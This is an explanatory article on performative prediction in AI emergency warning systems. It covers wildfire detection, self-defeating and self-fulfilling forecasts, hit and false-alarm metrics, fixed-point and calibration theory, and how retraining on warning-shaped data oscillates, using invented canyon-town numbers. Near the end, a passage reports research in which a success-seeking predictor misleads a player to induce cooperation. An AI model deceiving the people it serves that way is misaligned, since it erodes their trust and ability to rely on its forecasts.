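# Forecasts that change their own outcomes in AI-driven emergency warning systems

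## What does it mean for a warning to change what it predicts?

An emergency warning is a message about a physical danger, sent early enough for people to act. Public agencies issue warnings for storms, floods, wildfires and landslides, and each warning is based on a forecast, such as that a river will rise, a fire will cross a ridge, or people who stay may die. Unlike most forecasters, someone who forecasts deaths in a threatened town hopes to be wrong, and publishes the forecast so that people will leave. If people do leave, the record will show a forecast of deaths that did not occur.

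Human forecasters have long dealt with warnings that change the outcomes they predict. This becomes a technical problem when a machine learning model makes the forecast, because engineers train and evaluate the model on the record of what happened. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of research on predictions that influence their targets, points out that the usual mathematical formulation of machine learning assumes a model's predictions have no effect on the process that generates the data. Warnings break this assumption by design, since they are issued to change what happens.

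### From detection to harm

A wildfire warning starts with detection, when a person or an instrument notices smoke or heat. Tracy (2026), in *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires*, reported on how AI is used to spot fires sooner from orbit and from hilltops. California has one of the larger systems. Karen Howard of the Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, told a House subcommittee that the system's software examines images from more than 1,100 cameras. She said that, by the network's own count, it detected over 1,200 confirmed fires in 2023, some before anyone had called the emergency number. Howard (2025), in *Wildfire Management*, also listed false alerts among the limits of such software. Some operators have a person check each detection.

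The next step is to forecast the hazard, meaning the physical danger rather than the harm it does to people. For a wildfire, the forecast estimates where the flames will go and how fast. Analysts have used physics-based models for more than fifty years. The Rothermel model, which is common in the United States, uses wind, slope, and the amount and moisture of the vegetation. Researchers told Howard's office for a 2023 report that machine learning had mostly supplied better inputs to such models, and that its use for forecasting fire spread itself was still at an early stage. Hossain (2026), in *Drones Are Already on the Front Lines of Wildfire Response*, found that researchers were testing AI in forecasts of both fire and smoke.

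Officials such as Kelly Echeverria, the emergency management administrator of Washoe County, Nevada, then have to decide how to respond to the forecast, and for which streets. The strongest option is an evacuation order, an official instruction to leave an area now; an advisory warning only asks people to get ready. Echeverria explained the choice of evacuation zones to Earnest (2026) in *Did the wildfires leave you wondering how evacuation zones work?* AI produces some of the material used in such decisions. California's state fire agency uses it to map buildings, the cleared ground around them and evacuation routes across 31 million acres, according to FireRescue1's *CAL FIRE turns to AI mapping to sharpen wildfire planning* (2026). Caltech's *mITRAR* (2026) describes a platform, still in development, that would also propose a response. Jason Fallon of the US Wildland Fire Service told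 Falconer (2026), in *AI's growing role in wildfire response*, that fire officials remain in control of strategy.

The decision reaches the public as an alert by phone, siren or broadcast. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) summarises decades of research indicating that an effective message contains five things: what to do, by when, where, what the hazard is and what it can do, and who is speaking. Officials often write poor messages under pressure. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that chatbots could help them, provided that people take the resulting alerts seriously.

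People rarely act as soon as an alert arrives. They ask neighbours and relatives whether it is true, which researchers call milling. They also collect children from school, pack and fill the tank. The National Academies' review found that milling occurs regardless of the hazard or the technology used to deliver the message. The compliance rate, or compliance, is the share of warned people who eventually follow the warning's instructions. AI has a small role at this step too. A team led by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built a model that identifies safe routes through a burning building, so far only on a single floor (NIST, *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires*, 2026). Fallon's example of what a model can miss also applies here, because a model might not account for residents at the end of a road who have no cars.

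The last step is harm, which includes deaths, injuries and lost homes. AI tools affect it only through the earlier steps, but it is the outcome everyone in the chain cares about, so it is tempting to predict. It is also rare. Howard cited a federal average of 12 wildfire deaths a year in the whole United States, which gives a model few cases to learn from, even before accounting for how warnings affected them.

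### Which quantities react

The steps differ in how much a warning can change what is forecast. Some quantities do not react at all. An earthquake shakes the ground equally hard whether or not phones receive an alert first, and a bulletin does not slow the wind. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the example of Halley's comet, whose orbit is unaffected by astronomers' predictions. He argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that predictions become part of the situation in human affairs, but never in nature.

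Wildfire falls on both sides of that boundary. A fire is a natural process, but people start many fires and fight most of them, and forecasts can influence both. When a utility expects dry, windy weather, it may shut off power to keep damaged lines from sparking, and the forecast of ignitions then reduces their number. Warnings also affect how far a fire spreads, because firefighters act on them. Howard describes a case from June 2024 in which a utility company's cameras in Colorado detected smoke from a lightning strike and the system sent the exact location to first responders, who held the fire to 3 acres. A forecast that the fire would grow large would have looked wrong by evening. Some researchers now include the response in the forecast. Falconer describes a University of Washington team whose method predicts how several fires would develop under different levels of suppression, then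 recommends where to send crews.

Warnings most directly affect departures, traffic and deaths, since changing them is the purpose of the alert, but the changes can be harmful. Before Hurricane Rita made landfall in 2005, more than 3 million people left south and southeast Texas, and dozens died in accidents or from the heat in traffic jams that stretched across hundreds of miles. According to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?*, the evacuation contributed to more deaths than the storm did. That comparison leaves out any deaths the evacuation may have prevented. Rita struck a coast that many people had already left, and how many it would have killed had they stayed is unknown.

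Whether a warning can change what it predicts depends on the quantity being predicted, and one system may predict several. For example, if a system forecasts both wind speed and casualties, publishing those forecasts can change the number of casualties but not the wind speed.

### Forecasts that defeat or fulfil themselves

A self-defeating forecast makes the event it predicts less likely when people publish it or act on it. The Swiss village of Blatten, home to about 300 people, is an unusually clear case. In May 2025 geologists predicted an imminent rockslide above the village, and the residents left on 19 May (Burke 2025, *Swiss village engulfed by landslide, 1 person missing*). Over the following days, about 9 million cubic metres of rock fell onto the glacier above the village, according to DW's retrospective a year later, *Switzerland*. On 28 May the mass collapsed and buried most of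 the houses. *The exceptional ice-rock avalanche of Blatten in Valais (CH)*, from the Italian research institute CNR-IRPI, reports one person missing.

Geologists forecast the slide in Blatten correctly, since their forecast could not affect the mountainside. The evacuation implied a second forecast, of deaths, which proved almost completely wrong because people acted on it.

A self-fulfilling forecast makes the predicted event more likely by being published or acted on. After Hurricane Harvey flooded the Houston area in August 2017, word spread in Texas that petrol would run out. The Texas Tribune (2017) described cars queuing for fuel in Dallas, hundreds of miles from the flooding. Drivers normally refill when the tank is nearly empty, so a station needs only enough fuel each day for a small fraction of them. Once people feared a shortage, they topped up half-full tanks and pumps ran dry,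 which frightened more drivers. The R Street Institute's *The great Texas gas shortage of September 2017 is over* (2017) compares the episode to a bank run. The pumps ran dry even though the overall supply was adequate. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, insisted that there was no shortage, with 230 million barrels of refined products in storage nationally.

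Harvey had also shut down some refineries, so the Texas case does not isolate the effect of fear. A British episode comes closer, because there was no immediate constraint on supply. On 23 September 2021 the press obtained details of a private meeting about possible fuel delivery problems. Hofmann and Reinmuth (2025), in *Consumer Welfare and Misallocation in Panic Buying of Gasoline*, found that up to 40% more people than normal refuelled in the first five days, and that shortages lasted up to two weeks.

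A self-defeating forecast looks like a mistake, while a self-fulfilling one looks like a success. Merton warned that the prophet will cite the course of events as proof of having been right all along. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical model that decides who may receive a form of life support and rules out patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. Those patients do worse without the treatment, so the model appears to have judged them correctly. An evacuation planner who sent no buses to a street because a model predicted that nobody there would leave could see the prediction confirmed in the same way.

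Both definitions depend on a comparison with something that did not happen. Merton makes this explicit in his footnote on the "suicidal prophecy", where he compares behaviour after the prophecy with the course it would have taken without it. The modern term for what would have happened under a different decision, such as issuing no warning, is the counterfactual outcome. Nobody can observe it directly. In Blatten it is easy to imagine, because the debris lies on top of the houses. The Colorado fire is harder, because the response altered the hazard as well as the harm, and the 3 burnt acres give little sign of whether the fire would otherwise have stopped at 30 or at 30,000.

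### Hits, misses and false alarms

Agencies that issue warnings score their performance with a four-cell table that sorts every case by whether a warning went out and whether the event happened.

| | Event happened | Event did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning issued** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning issued** | Miss | Correct silence |

The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings not followed by the predicted event, calculated as false alarms divided by hits plus false alarms. The probability of detection is the share of events that had a warning, calculated as hits divided by hits plus misses. Improving one score tends to worsen the other, because an agency that warns more readily will miss fewer events but raise more false alarms. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of US tornado warnings in the five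 years before the study were false alarms.

Whether a warning changes what it predicts depends on what counts as "the event". The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a hit if a tornado touched down inside the warned area while the warning was in force, and as a false alarm otherwise. Families who take shelter do not affect that count, so the 74% reflects the difficulty of forecasting tornadoes and includes no prevented disasters. A warning that touchdown confirms is a hit whether everyone ignored it or it saved a whole street, so the scores do not measure how the public responds, as Trainor and colleagues stress.

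If an agency counts harm instead of hazards, it records a warning that prevented a disaster as a false alarm rather than a hit. The Blatten warning is a hit if the event is the landslide, but a false alarm if the event is "many villagers killed", and the better the evacuation, the more clearly it counts as one. Wildfire agencies can have this problem even when they count hazards, because a warning that a fire will reach a town also becomes a false alarm if crews stop the fire first.

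Few members of the public ever see such a table, but many make the same comparison informally. Writing about severe-weather warnings in New Zealand in May 2026, The Spinoff observed that people often judge a warning by what happened rather than by what could reasonably have happened, and use the outcome as a reason to discount the next one. Whether people actually respond less after false alarms, known as the cry-wolf effect, is a separate and disputed question.

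### A canyon town

In an invented example, a town in a dry canyon has days of high fire danger. On each of these days, the chance that a fire kills someone is 10% if nobody leaves and 2% if everybody leaves. Officials warn the town on 100 such days, and a warning counts as a hit only if somebody dies.

| 100 warned days (invented numbers) | Hits: days with a death | False alarms: days without | False alarm ratio |
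|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever leaves | 10 | 90 | 90% |
| Everybody always leaves | 2 | 98 | 98% |

On average, compliance spares the town eight deadly days but worsens both the false alarm ratio and the probability of detection. The false alarm ratio rises from 90% to 98%. To calculate the probability of detection, suppose that one more deadly fire breaks out on a day without a warning (also an invented figure). The system then catches 10 of 11 deadly days, or 91%, if residents ignore the warnings, and 2 of 3, or 67%, if they obey.

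A published probability has the same problem. Suppose that everyone leaves the town when the stated risk is 10% and nobody leaves when it is 2%. If the model publishes 10% on all 100 days, everyone leaves each time, deaths occur on about 2 days, and the forecast looks five times too high. If it publishes 2%, everyone stays, deaths occur on about 10 days, and the forecast looks five times too low. A forecast is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen one time in ten. Neither forecast is calibrated, even though 10% is the correct risk if people stay and 2% if they leave. The underestimate does far more harm because it leads to deaths, while the overestimate damages the model's reputation.

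One remedy is to publish both numbers, each with its condition attached. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example in which people practice social distancing if the forecast is for many Covid-19 infections, which keeps infections low, but not if it is for few, so infections climb. A forecast of many infections without distancing and few with it stays true after publication, because publishing it affects infections only by changing whether people distance, and the forecast already covers both cases. "10% if nobody leaves, 2% if everybody leaves" has the same form. But on any given day the town does one or the other, so only one half of the forecast can be checked against what happened. Officials and residents also tend to ask for a single figure. Whether any figure between 2% and 10% would come true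 once published depends on how many people leave at each level of stated risk.

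## Can a public forecast be accurate when people act on it?

Economists argued over this question long before anyone trained a model on evacuation records. By the late 1920s, groups at Harvard, in Frankfurt and in Berlin were publishing regular economic forecasts. Oskar Morgenstern, an Austrian economist who later helped to found game theory, argued in *Wirtschaftsprognose* ("Economic Forecasting", 1928) that such forecasting could not succeed. He wrote the book during a fellowship at Harvard.

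Walter Friedman's *Fortune Tellers* (2014), a history of early economic forecasters, describes two objections to economic forecasting. The first was that an economy is too complex to show the regular patterns that Harvard's forecasters were looking for. Better data or theory might answer that objection, but not the second, which was that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". For example, merchants who read that prices will fall in the autumn may sell in the summer, making prices fall earlier than forecast.

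Morgenstern compared the problem to the contest between Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty, in which each man tries to guess the other's next move while knowing that the other is doing the same. A forecaster who allows for the public's reaction must also allow for the public expecting this, and so on without end. MacTutor's *Oskar Morgenstern* quotes a 1935 article in which he wrote that knowledge can never break this chain and that only "an arbitrary act" can.

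The book concluded that forecasting with economic theory and statistics was impossible in principle. *Geschichte der quantitativen Konjunkturprognose-Evaluation in Deutschland* (Antholz, 2006), a history of how German economists checked their forecasts, reports that this view shaped the country's economics for decades. In February 1928 Berlin's institute for business-cycle research suggested that the next few years might be calmer, and the Great Depression began the year after. This seemed to support the book's conclusion, but the timing does not establish that the forecast was self-defeating, meaning that its prediction of calm helped cause the crash. The institute could have missed the slump through ignorance alone.

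### The fixed-point reply

Two papers from 1954 disputed the view that a public forecast can't be accurate when people act on it. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, studied the price of a commodity whose suppliers read the forecast. Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* studied polls, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or towards the one who is behind.

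In both papers, publishing a forecast can change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster does not publish, from a public one. They asked whether there is at least one number a forecaster could publish that would still come true after publication.

When the forecast is a single number, the argument needs only elementary calculus. Call the published forecast p and the outcome that follows it R(p), both percentages between 0 and 100. The forecast is accurate if R(p) = p, which makes p a fixed point of R. A forecast of 0% is either accurate or too low, since the outcome cannot be below 0%. Likewise, a forecast of 100% is either accurate or too high. If neither is accurate, the outcome is above the forecast at 0% and below it at 100%. If R is also continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly, the outcome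 must equal the forecast somewhere in between.

*Performative Prediction* illustrates this with a line drawn across a square. The horizontal axis is the forecast, the vertical axis is the outcome, and the two are equal along the diagonal. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square or lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal, and at that point the forecast is accurate. For several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

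The argument holds whether people react sensibly or perversely, as long as their combined reaction to the forecast has no jumps. Morgenstern's chain of guesses can stop at a fixed point, because working out how everyone will react to the forecast there leads back to the same forecast.

More than one forecast may be accurate once people act on it. If the outcome falls as the forecast rises, as officials hope when they warn of deaths, at most one forecast can match its outcome. If the outcome rises with the forecast, several may. For example, a forecast that petrol stations will run dry could come true if drivers hear and believe it, and so could a forecast that they will not.

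### The accurate forecast for the canyon town

In the invented canyon town, the chance of a death on a high-danger day is 10% if nobody leaves and 2% if everybody leaves. Suppose the share of residents who leave rises in proportion to the published risk, reaching everybody at 10%, and each departure lowers the true risk by the same amount. If p is the published risk as a fraction, the share leaving is 10p and the true risk is 0.10 − 0.08 × 10p, or 0.10 − 0.8p.

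| Published risk (all numbers invented) | Share who leave | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 2% | 20% | 8.4% |
| 5.6% | 56% | 5.6% |
| 8% | 80% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 100% | 2% |

An accurate forecast must satisfy p = 0.10 − 0.8p, so 1.8p = 0.10 and p is about 0.056, or 5.6%. No other forecast is accurate, because the actual risk would be above any lower forecast and below any higher one. This includes forecasts above 10%, where everyone has already left and the risk stays at 2%.

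The town has little reason to want this accurate forecast. If officials publish 5.6% on 100 days, somebody dies on five or six of them, compared with about two if they publish the inaccurate 10%. The economists of 1928 and 1954 were arguing about whether a forecast could come true. That may be all a forecaster of commodity prices needs to consider, but an emergency agency also has to care which outcome its forecast leads to.

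### Knowing the response in advance

The 1954 argument proves that an accurate forecast exists but gives no method for finding it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never learn it. The accurate forecast depends on the level of belief. If the canyon town's residents were half as responsive, so that only half left at a published 10% (again an invented figure), the true risk would be 0.10 − 0.4p and the accurate forecast would rise to 7.1%. If an official kept publishing 5.6%, deaths would occur on 7.8% of days.

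Palacio-Vera finds that public predictions can be correct under some conditions, using a model in which people revise their expectations after each mistake. The model has two main types of people. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a road they expect to be busy. "Trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant share of the group are hermits and a correct private prediction is possible, a correct public prediction is also possible, even when forecasters do not know how much people believe them. If everyone is a tracker, a public prediction can be correct even when a private one cannot, but only if people fully believe it.

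An evacuation could involve both types. Some residents may stay because they expect the road to be jammed, while others leave because their neighbours are packing. Which result applies to a given town would then depend on the mix of the two types, which can't be determined from theory.

Continuity may also be insufficient when a forecast covers more than one market. Jordan (1980) studied this problem for a whole economy under uncertainty in *On the predictability of economic events*. The main result is that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved.

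A real town's response is never strictly continuous, because people leave one at a time. This matters little if they decide to leave at different levels of risk. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, each departure would lower the risk by 0.008 percentage points, so the best available forecast would be off by at most that much. A large jump occurs only when many people respond to the same level of risk.

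### When everyone reacts at one threshold

Suppose instead that everyone in the canyon town leaves when the published risk is 5% or more, and nobody leaves when it is lower. The true risk is then 10% after any forecast below 5% and 2% after any forecast of 5% or more, so no published figure can be accurate.

Officials can still make the forecast right on average by choosing at random each day whether to publish 5% or a figure just below it, such as 4.99%. If q is the share of days on which they publish 5%, the average risk is 2% × q + 10% × (1 − q), which equals 5% when q is 62.5%.

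| Announcement (all numbers invented) | Days | Who leaves | Days with a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | Everyone | 10 |
| 4.99% | 300 | Nobody | 30 |
| Both together | 800 | | 40, or 5% |

The contest between Holmes and Moriarty has a similar solution. If each man picks his route at random, neither can outguess the other.

Whether the mixture counts as calibrated depends on how strict the check is. The loosest check compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of deaths, and the two match almost exactly. A stricter check groups the days by the forecast officials announced. If the evaluator rounds forecasts to whole percentages, the mixture passes, because all 800 days count as 5% days and somebody died on 5% of them. If the evaluator separates 4.99% from 5%, the mixture fails badly, with deaths on 10% of the days in one group and 2% in the other.

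The method therefore relies on residents reacting completely to a difference that the evaluator ignores. If the agency rounded its figures before publishing them, everyone would see 5% and leave. The method also leads to more deaths. Publishing 5% every day would mean about 16 deadly days out of 800 instead of 40. The other 24 happen because officials decide by lot not to publish the figure that would have made people leave.

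### Calibration against any response

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends the idea of mixing and adds a way to find the forecast, which the 1954 papers lacked. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always reach calibration efficiently, however abruptly outcomes react to the forecast.

The method starts with an online calibration algorithm, which makes a series of forecasts against an opponent who sees each one before choosing the outcome. The opponent can make the event happen whenever the stated chance is low, but the algorithm can still succeed because its errors only need to cancel over time.

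One such algorithm, called K29, keeps a record of its past errors. Before each new forecast, it adds up these errors for each candidate figure, typically giving more weight to errors from forecasts close to that figure. Suppose that forecasts near 3% were too low and forecasts near 7% were too high. The algorithm searches between them for a figure at which the weighted errors sum to zero, and publishes it. Whatever the opponent does next, the errors cannot keep building up in one direction. If the sum never reaches zero, the algorithm publishes 100% if its past forecasts were too low overall, after weighting, and 0% if they were too high.

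A figure with a zero sum must exist between one with a positive sum and one with a negative sum, because the weights change smoothly from one figure to the next. This is the 1954 argument again, except that it now requires continuity in the forecaster's own weights instead of in the public's reaction, so it holds however abruptly the public reacts.

To turn this into a finished forecaster, Perdomo runs the algorithm on n real cases. For each one, the algorithm publishes a forecast, records the outcome and saves the forecasting rule it used. For every later case, the finished forecaster picks one of the n saved rules at random and publishes that rule's forecast. In the canyon town where everyone reacts at 5%, nearly all of its forecasts would have to be just above or just below 5%, because at any other figure the errors would all be in the same direction.

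The guarantee concerns a list of checks that an evaluator chooses in advance. Let x stand for the known features of a case, such as the wind or the neighbourhood, p for the forecast and y for the outcome. Each check c gives the case a weight between −1 and 1 that may depend on x and p. The forecaster does well on the check if the average of c(x, p) × (p − y) is close to zero. A check that gives every case a weight of 1 compares the average forecast with the average outcome, which is the standard that the 1954 papers used. Other checks can look for errors in one neighbourhood or at high stated risks. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average for every check on the list is no further from zero than

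Regret(n)/n + 4√((log |C| + log(1/δ))/n)

where |C| is the number of checks and Regret(n) is a limit on the total error that the online algorithm can build up over n rounds. For good algorithms this limit grows only as fast as the square root of n. Four times as many cases therefore halve the possible error.

The theorem requires outcomes to lie within a bounded range, as probabilities and yes-or-no events do. It also assumes that new cases come from a fixed population, and that a forecast can affect the outcome of a case but not its features. The outcome must depend only on those features and the forecast published for that case, in the same way every time. Real towns could easily violate these conditions. Residents may remember last month's forecast or react to what officials told the next street, and repeated warnings may lead them to clear brush, which the model uses as a feature. The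 results for K29 also cover checks that change smoothly with the forecast, so none of these checks can sharply separate 4.99% from 5%.

"Efficiently" here refers to how fast the need for data and computing time grows, and the amounts needed can still be large. With a single check and 95% confidence, n must reach about 480,000 before the second term of the formula alone falls to one percentage point. The formula describes a worst case, and actual errors would usually be much smaller. But no single town has anywhere near that many dangerous days, so the guarantee provides little assurance about a forecast of deaths based on a few hundred of them.

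Perdomo also proves that a forecaster can meet this standard and still be useless. In the example, the chance of an event is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if the forecast is above 50%. No single figure is accurate, but a forecaster who picks at random, with equal odds, between 50% and a figure very slightly above it can pass every smooth check to any desired precision. The forecasts are practically the same every time, so they explain none of the variation in what happens.

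The forecaster also has the highest performative risk possible in the example. Performative risk is the average error on the data that arise once a forecaster is in use. Measured as the squared difference between forecast and outcome, this forecaster's error is about 0.25. Someone who always published 0% would have an error of 0.01, because the event would then happen only 1% of the time and be easier to predict than one that happens half the time. Perdomo shows that, for yes-or-no outcomes, suitably calibrated forecasters are performatively stable, meaning that retraining them on the data they produce would not change them. The example shows that they can still be far from performatively optimal, which would require the lowest performative risk available.

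The canyon town with the single threshold gives a milder version of this result. The calibrated mixture has a squared error of 0.0475, while publishing 5% every day has an error of 0.0205 and leads to fewer deaths. The forecast with the lower error is also safer here, but only because the response makes deaths rarer as the forecast rises. In Perdomo's example, always publishing 100% gives the same low error as always publishing 0%. If the event were a death, a forecaster judged only on error would have no reason to prefer the 0% forecast, which would prevent nearly all deaths, to the 100% forecast, which would cause nearly all of them.

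### Accurate forecasts in a group that must cooperate

So far the town's residents have reacted only to the published risk. If they also react to what they think other people will do, more than one forecast can be accurate, with very different consequences. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2025) examines this in a collective-risk game, where a group avoids a disaster only if enough members cooperate.

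Each player starts with some wealth and may give up part of it to cooperate. If the share of cooperators reaches a threshold, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, each player risks losing it. All the players want the group to succeed, but each prefers that others pay for it. When cooperating costs less than the expected loss from a disaster, a player gains by cooperating only if the group would otherwise be exactly one cooperator short.

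A predictor announces what each player will do, and the players respond. After every round, the developers retrain it to match what the players just did. Suppose a group of 100 needs 50 cooperators to succeed (invented numbers) and everyone believes the predictor. If it predicts 60 cooperators, each player concludes that the group will succeed without them. If it predicts 30, each player concludes that one more cooperator would make no difference. Nobody cooperates in either case, so retraining brings the prediction to zero. Nobody then has a reason to cooperate alone, so every later prediction is perfectly accurate while the group does as badly as it can.

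A prediction of exactly 50 would also be accurate, and the group would succeed. Each of the 50 predicted cooperators would see that the group needed them, and the other 50 would see that it did not. But retraining for accuracy does not lead towards that prediction. If the first prediction is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, the chance of starting at exactly 50 is 1 in 101. Góis and colleagues prove that, in general, retraining settles within two steps and the probability of nobody cooperating approaches 1 as the group grows.

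The proof depends on strong assumptions. Every player trusts the predictor completely and permanently, each prediction is a plain yes or no, everyone belongs to one group, and success requires more than one cooperator. Players also calculate their best response exactly and care only about their own payoff. Clearing brush around houses resembles this game if a town is safe once enough households have done the work. Evacuation resembles it less, because a person who leaves a burning canyon is safer whether or not the neighbours leave.

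In other parts of the work, trust depends on the predictor's record. Each player compares the public prediction with their own prior expectation of how their neighbours would behave, and uses Bayes' rule to shift trust towards whichever gave the observed behaviour a higher probability. Góis and colleagues simulated 20 such players on a network, each interacting only with their neighbours. When the neural network making the predictions was trained for accuracy, cooperation was very low unless the threshold was as low as 20% or 30%. Training it to increase the number of successful groups led to more cooperation but less accurate predictions.

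On some networks, no prediction can be accurate and also lead every group to success. Suppose three players stand in a line, and each player's group consists of that player and any immediate neighbours. A group succeeds if at least two-thirds of its members cooperate. Each end player's group has two members, so both must cooperate, while the middle player's group has three members and needs only two cooperators. If all three cooperated, the middle player would stop because their own group would still succeed, and both end groups would fail. The only accurate prediction is that nobody cooperates. A predictor that aims for success has to mislead the middle player slightly, which lowers trust, and then rebuild that trust before misleading the player again. To find such a strategy, the designers gave the predictor a correct model of how the players decide and how they update their trust. An emergency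 agency would have to estimate both from how residents responded to earlier warnings.

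## What goes wrong when a model is retrained on data its warnings have shaped?

The methods described so far require a forecaster to look for a figure that will come true. Developers of machine learning models usually take the simpler approach of retraining a model on newer records when its errors grow. This works well if the world has changed for outside reasons, such as a drought drying out the vegetation. But if the model's own warnings have changed the records, each new model learns from the effects of the previous model's warnings.

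Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues described this loop mathematically in *Performative Prediction*, the 2020 paper that founded the field and has the same main title as the later review. They studied when repeated retraining settles on a stable model and how good that model is.

### A map from models to data

In this framework, a model is a set of adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as θ. In the invented canyon town, θ is the single number that officials publish on every high-danger day as the risk of a death. The framework centers on the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the probabilities of the records that could arise once model θ is in use. Each record, Z, contains the features of a case, such as wind and location, and its outcome.

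A loss function, ℓ(Z; θ), measures the model's error on one record. With E for the average, performative risk is:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Because θ appears twice, changing the model changes both its forecasts and the outcomes that developers compare them with. The performatively optimal model is the one with the lowest PR(θ).

Performative stability is a different test. Developers deploy a model, collect the records that follow, and look for the model with the lowest average loss on those records. If they get the same model back, it is stable. Repeated retraining, which the paper calls repeated risk minimisation, carries out this search again and again:

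θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on records drawn from D(θₜ)

If θ stops changing, the model is stable.

### Retraining in the canyon town

Suppose the town's developers score forecasts by squared error, counting a day with a death as 1 and any other day as 0. The single forecast with the lowest average squared error is then the share of days with a death. After each fire season, retraining replaces the published risk with that season's share.

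In the version of the town where people leave in proportion to the published risk p, the true risk is 0.10 − 0.8p, or 2% once p reaches 10%. The first model is trained on years without forecasts, when nobody left, so it publishes 10%. We assume for now that each season has enough high-danger days for the record to match the true risk, with no variation due to chance.

| Season (all numbers invented) | Published risk | Share who leave | High-danger days with a death |
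|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 84% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 3.3% | 33% | 7.4% |
| 5 | 7.4% | 74% | 4.1% |
| 6 | 4.1% | 41% | 6.7% |

The forecasts alternate above and below 5.6%, the only forecast that comes true when published in this town. The gap shrinks by a fifth with each retraining, so after ten retrainings the forecast is within half a percentage point of 5.6%. The second season is the most harmful. Because warnings worked in the first season, the retrained model publishes a forecast of 2%, four in five residents stay, and deaths occur on more than four times as many days as in the first season.

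### Why retraining can converge

The paper's main theorem gives conditions under which retraining must settle. It relies on three constants.

The first, ε, limits how strongly the data react to the model. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models θ and θ′,

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖

Here ‖θ − θ′‖ is the distance between the two sets of parameters, and W₁ is the earth mover's distance between the two distributions. If each distribution were a pile of earth, W₁ would be the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times the distance it moves. For a yes-or-no outcome, W₁ is the difference between the two probabilities of a yes.

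The other two constants describe the loss function. It is β-jointly smooth if a change in θ or in the record Z changes its slope with respect to θ by at most β times the size of that change. It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere, so that at θ it lies at least (γ/2)‖θ − θ′‖² above its tangent at θ′.

Write G(θ) for the model that results from retraining on the data of model θ. If the loss is β-jointly smooth and γ-strongly convex, and the distribution map is ε-sensitive, then

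‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)‖θ − θ′‖

If also ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a unique performatively stable model θₛ from any starting model θ₀, and after t retrainings

‖θₜ − θₛ‖ ≤ (εβ/γ)ᵗ‖θ₀ − θₛ‖

To see why, take two models a distance d apart. Sensitivity means their data differ by at most εd, and smoothness means this difference can change the slope of the average loss by at most βεd. Strong convexity means the average loss is bowl-shaped, with a slope that rises by at least γ per unit of distance from the minimum, so the change in slope can move the minimum by at most βεd/γ. Each retrained model is at the minimum for its data, so the two retrained models are at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original two. When that factor is below 1, each retraining brings any two models closer together, and by Banach's fixed-point theorem, repeated retraining converges to the same model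 from any starting point.

For squared error on a single forecast, β and γ are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. This means that raising the published risk by one percentage point must change the true risk by less than one point. In the canyon town it changes by 0.8 points, so each swing is 0.8 times as large as the one before.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. In one of their examples, the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, so a tiny change in its slope can move its minimum from one end of the range to the other. The retrained model then alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly it affects the data.

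### A town that reacts too sharply

Now suppose that residents are more easily alarmed, and all of them have left by the time the published risk p reaches 5%. The true risk is 0.10 − 1.6p when p is below 5% and 2% when it is higher (these numbers are also invented). A one-point rise in the forecast can now lower the risk by 1.6 points, so the theorem no longer applies. Retraining gives forecasts of 10%, 2%, 6.8%, 2%, 6.8%, and keeps alternating between the last two values. A stable forecast exists at about 3.8%, but retraining moves the forecast away from it because each round multiplies any small gap by 1.6.

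Each model in this cycle fits the previous season perfectly but predicts the coming season badly. When the forecast is 6.8%, everyone leaves and deaths occur on 2% of days. The next model therefore forecasts 2%, so only 40% of people leave and deaths occur on 6.8% of days.

The swings are larger if the agency sends an evacuation order whenever the model's figure is at least 5% and otherwise sends nothing. Nobody leaves without an order, so the risk is 10% in a season without orders and 2% in a season with them. The retrained figure therefore alternates between 10% and 2%, and the agency sends orders one season and none the next. *Performative Prediction* gives a similar toy example, in which the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. No stable model exists in that example, and retraining produces forecasts that alternate between 1 and 0.

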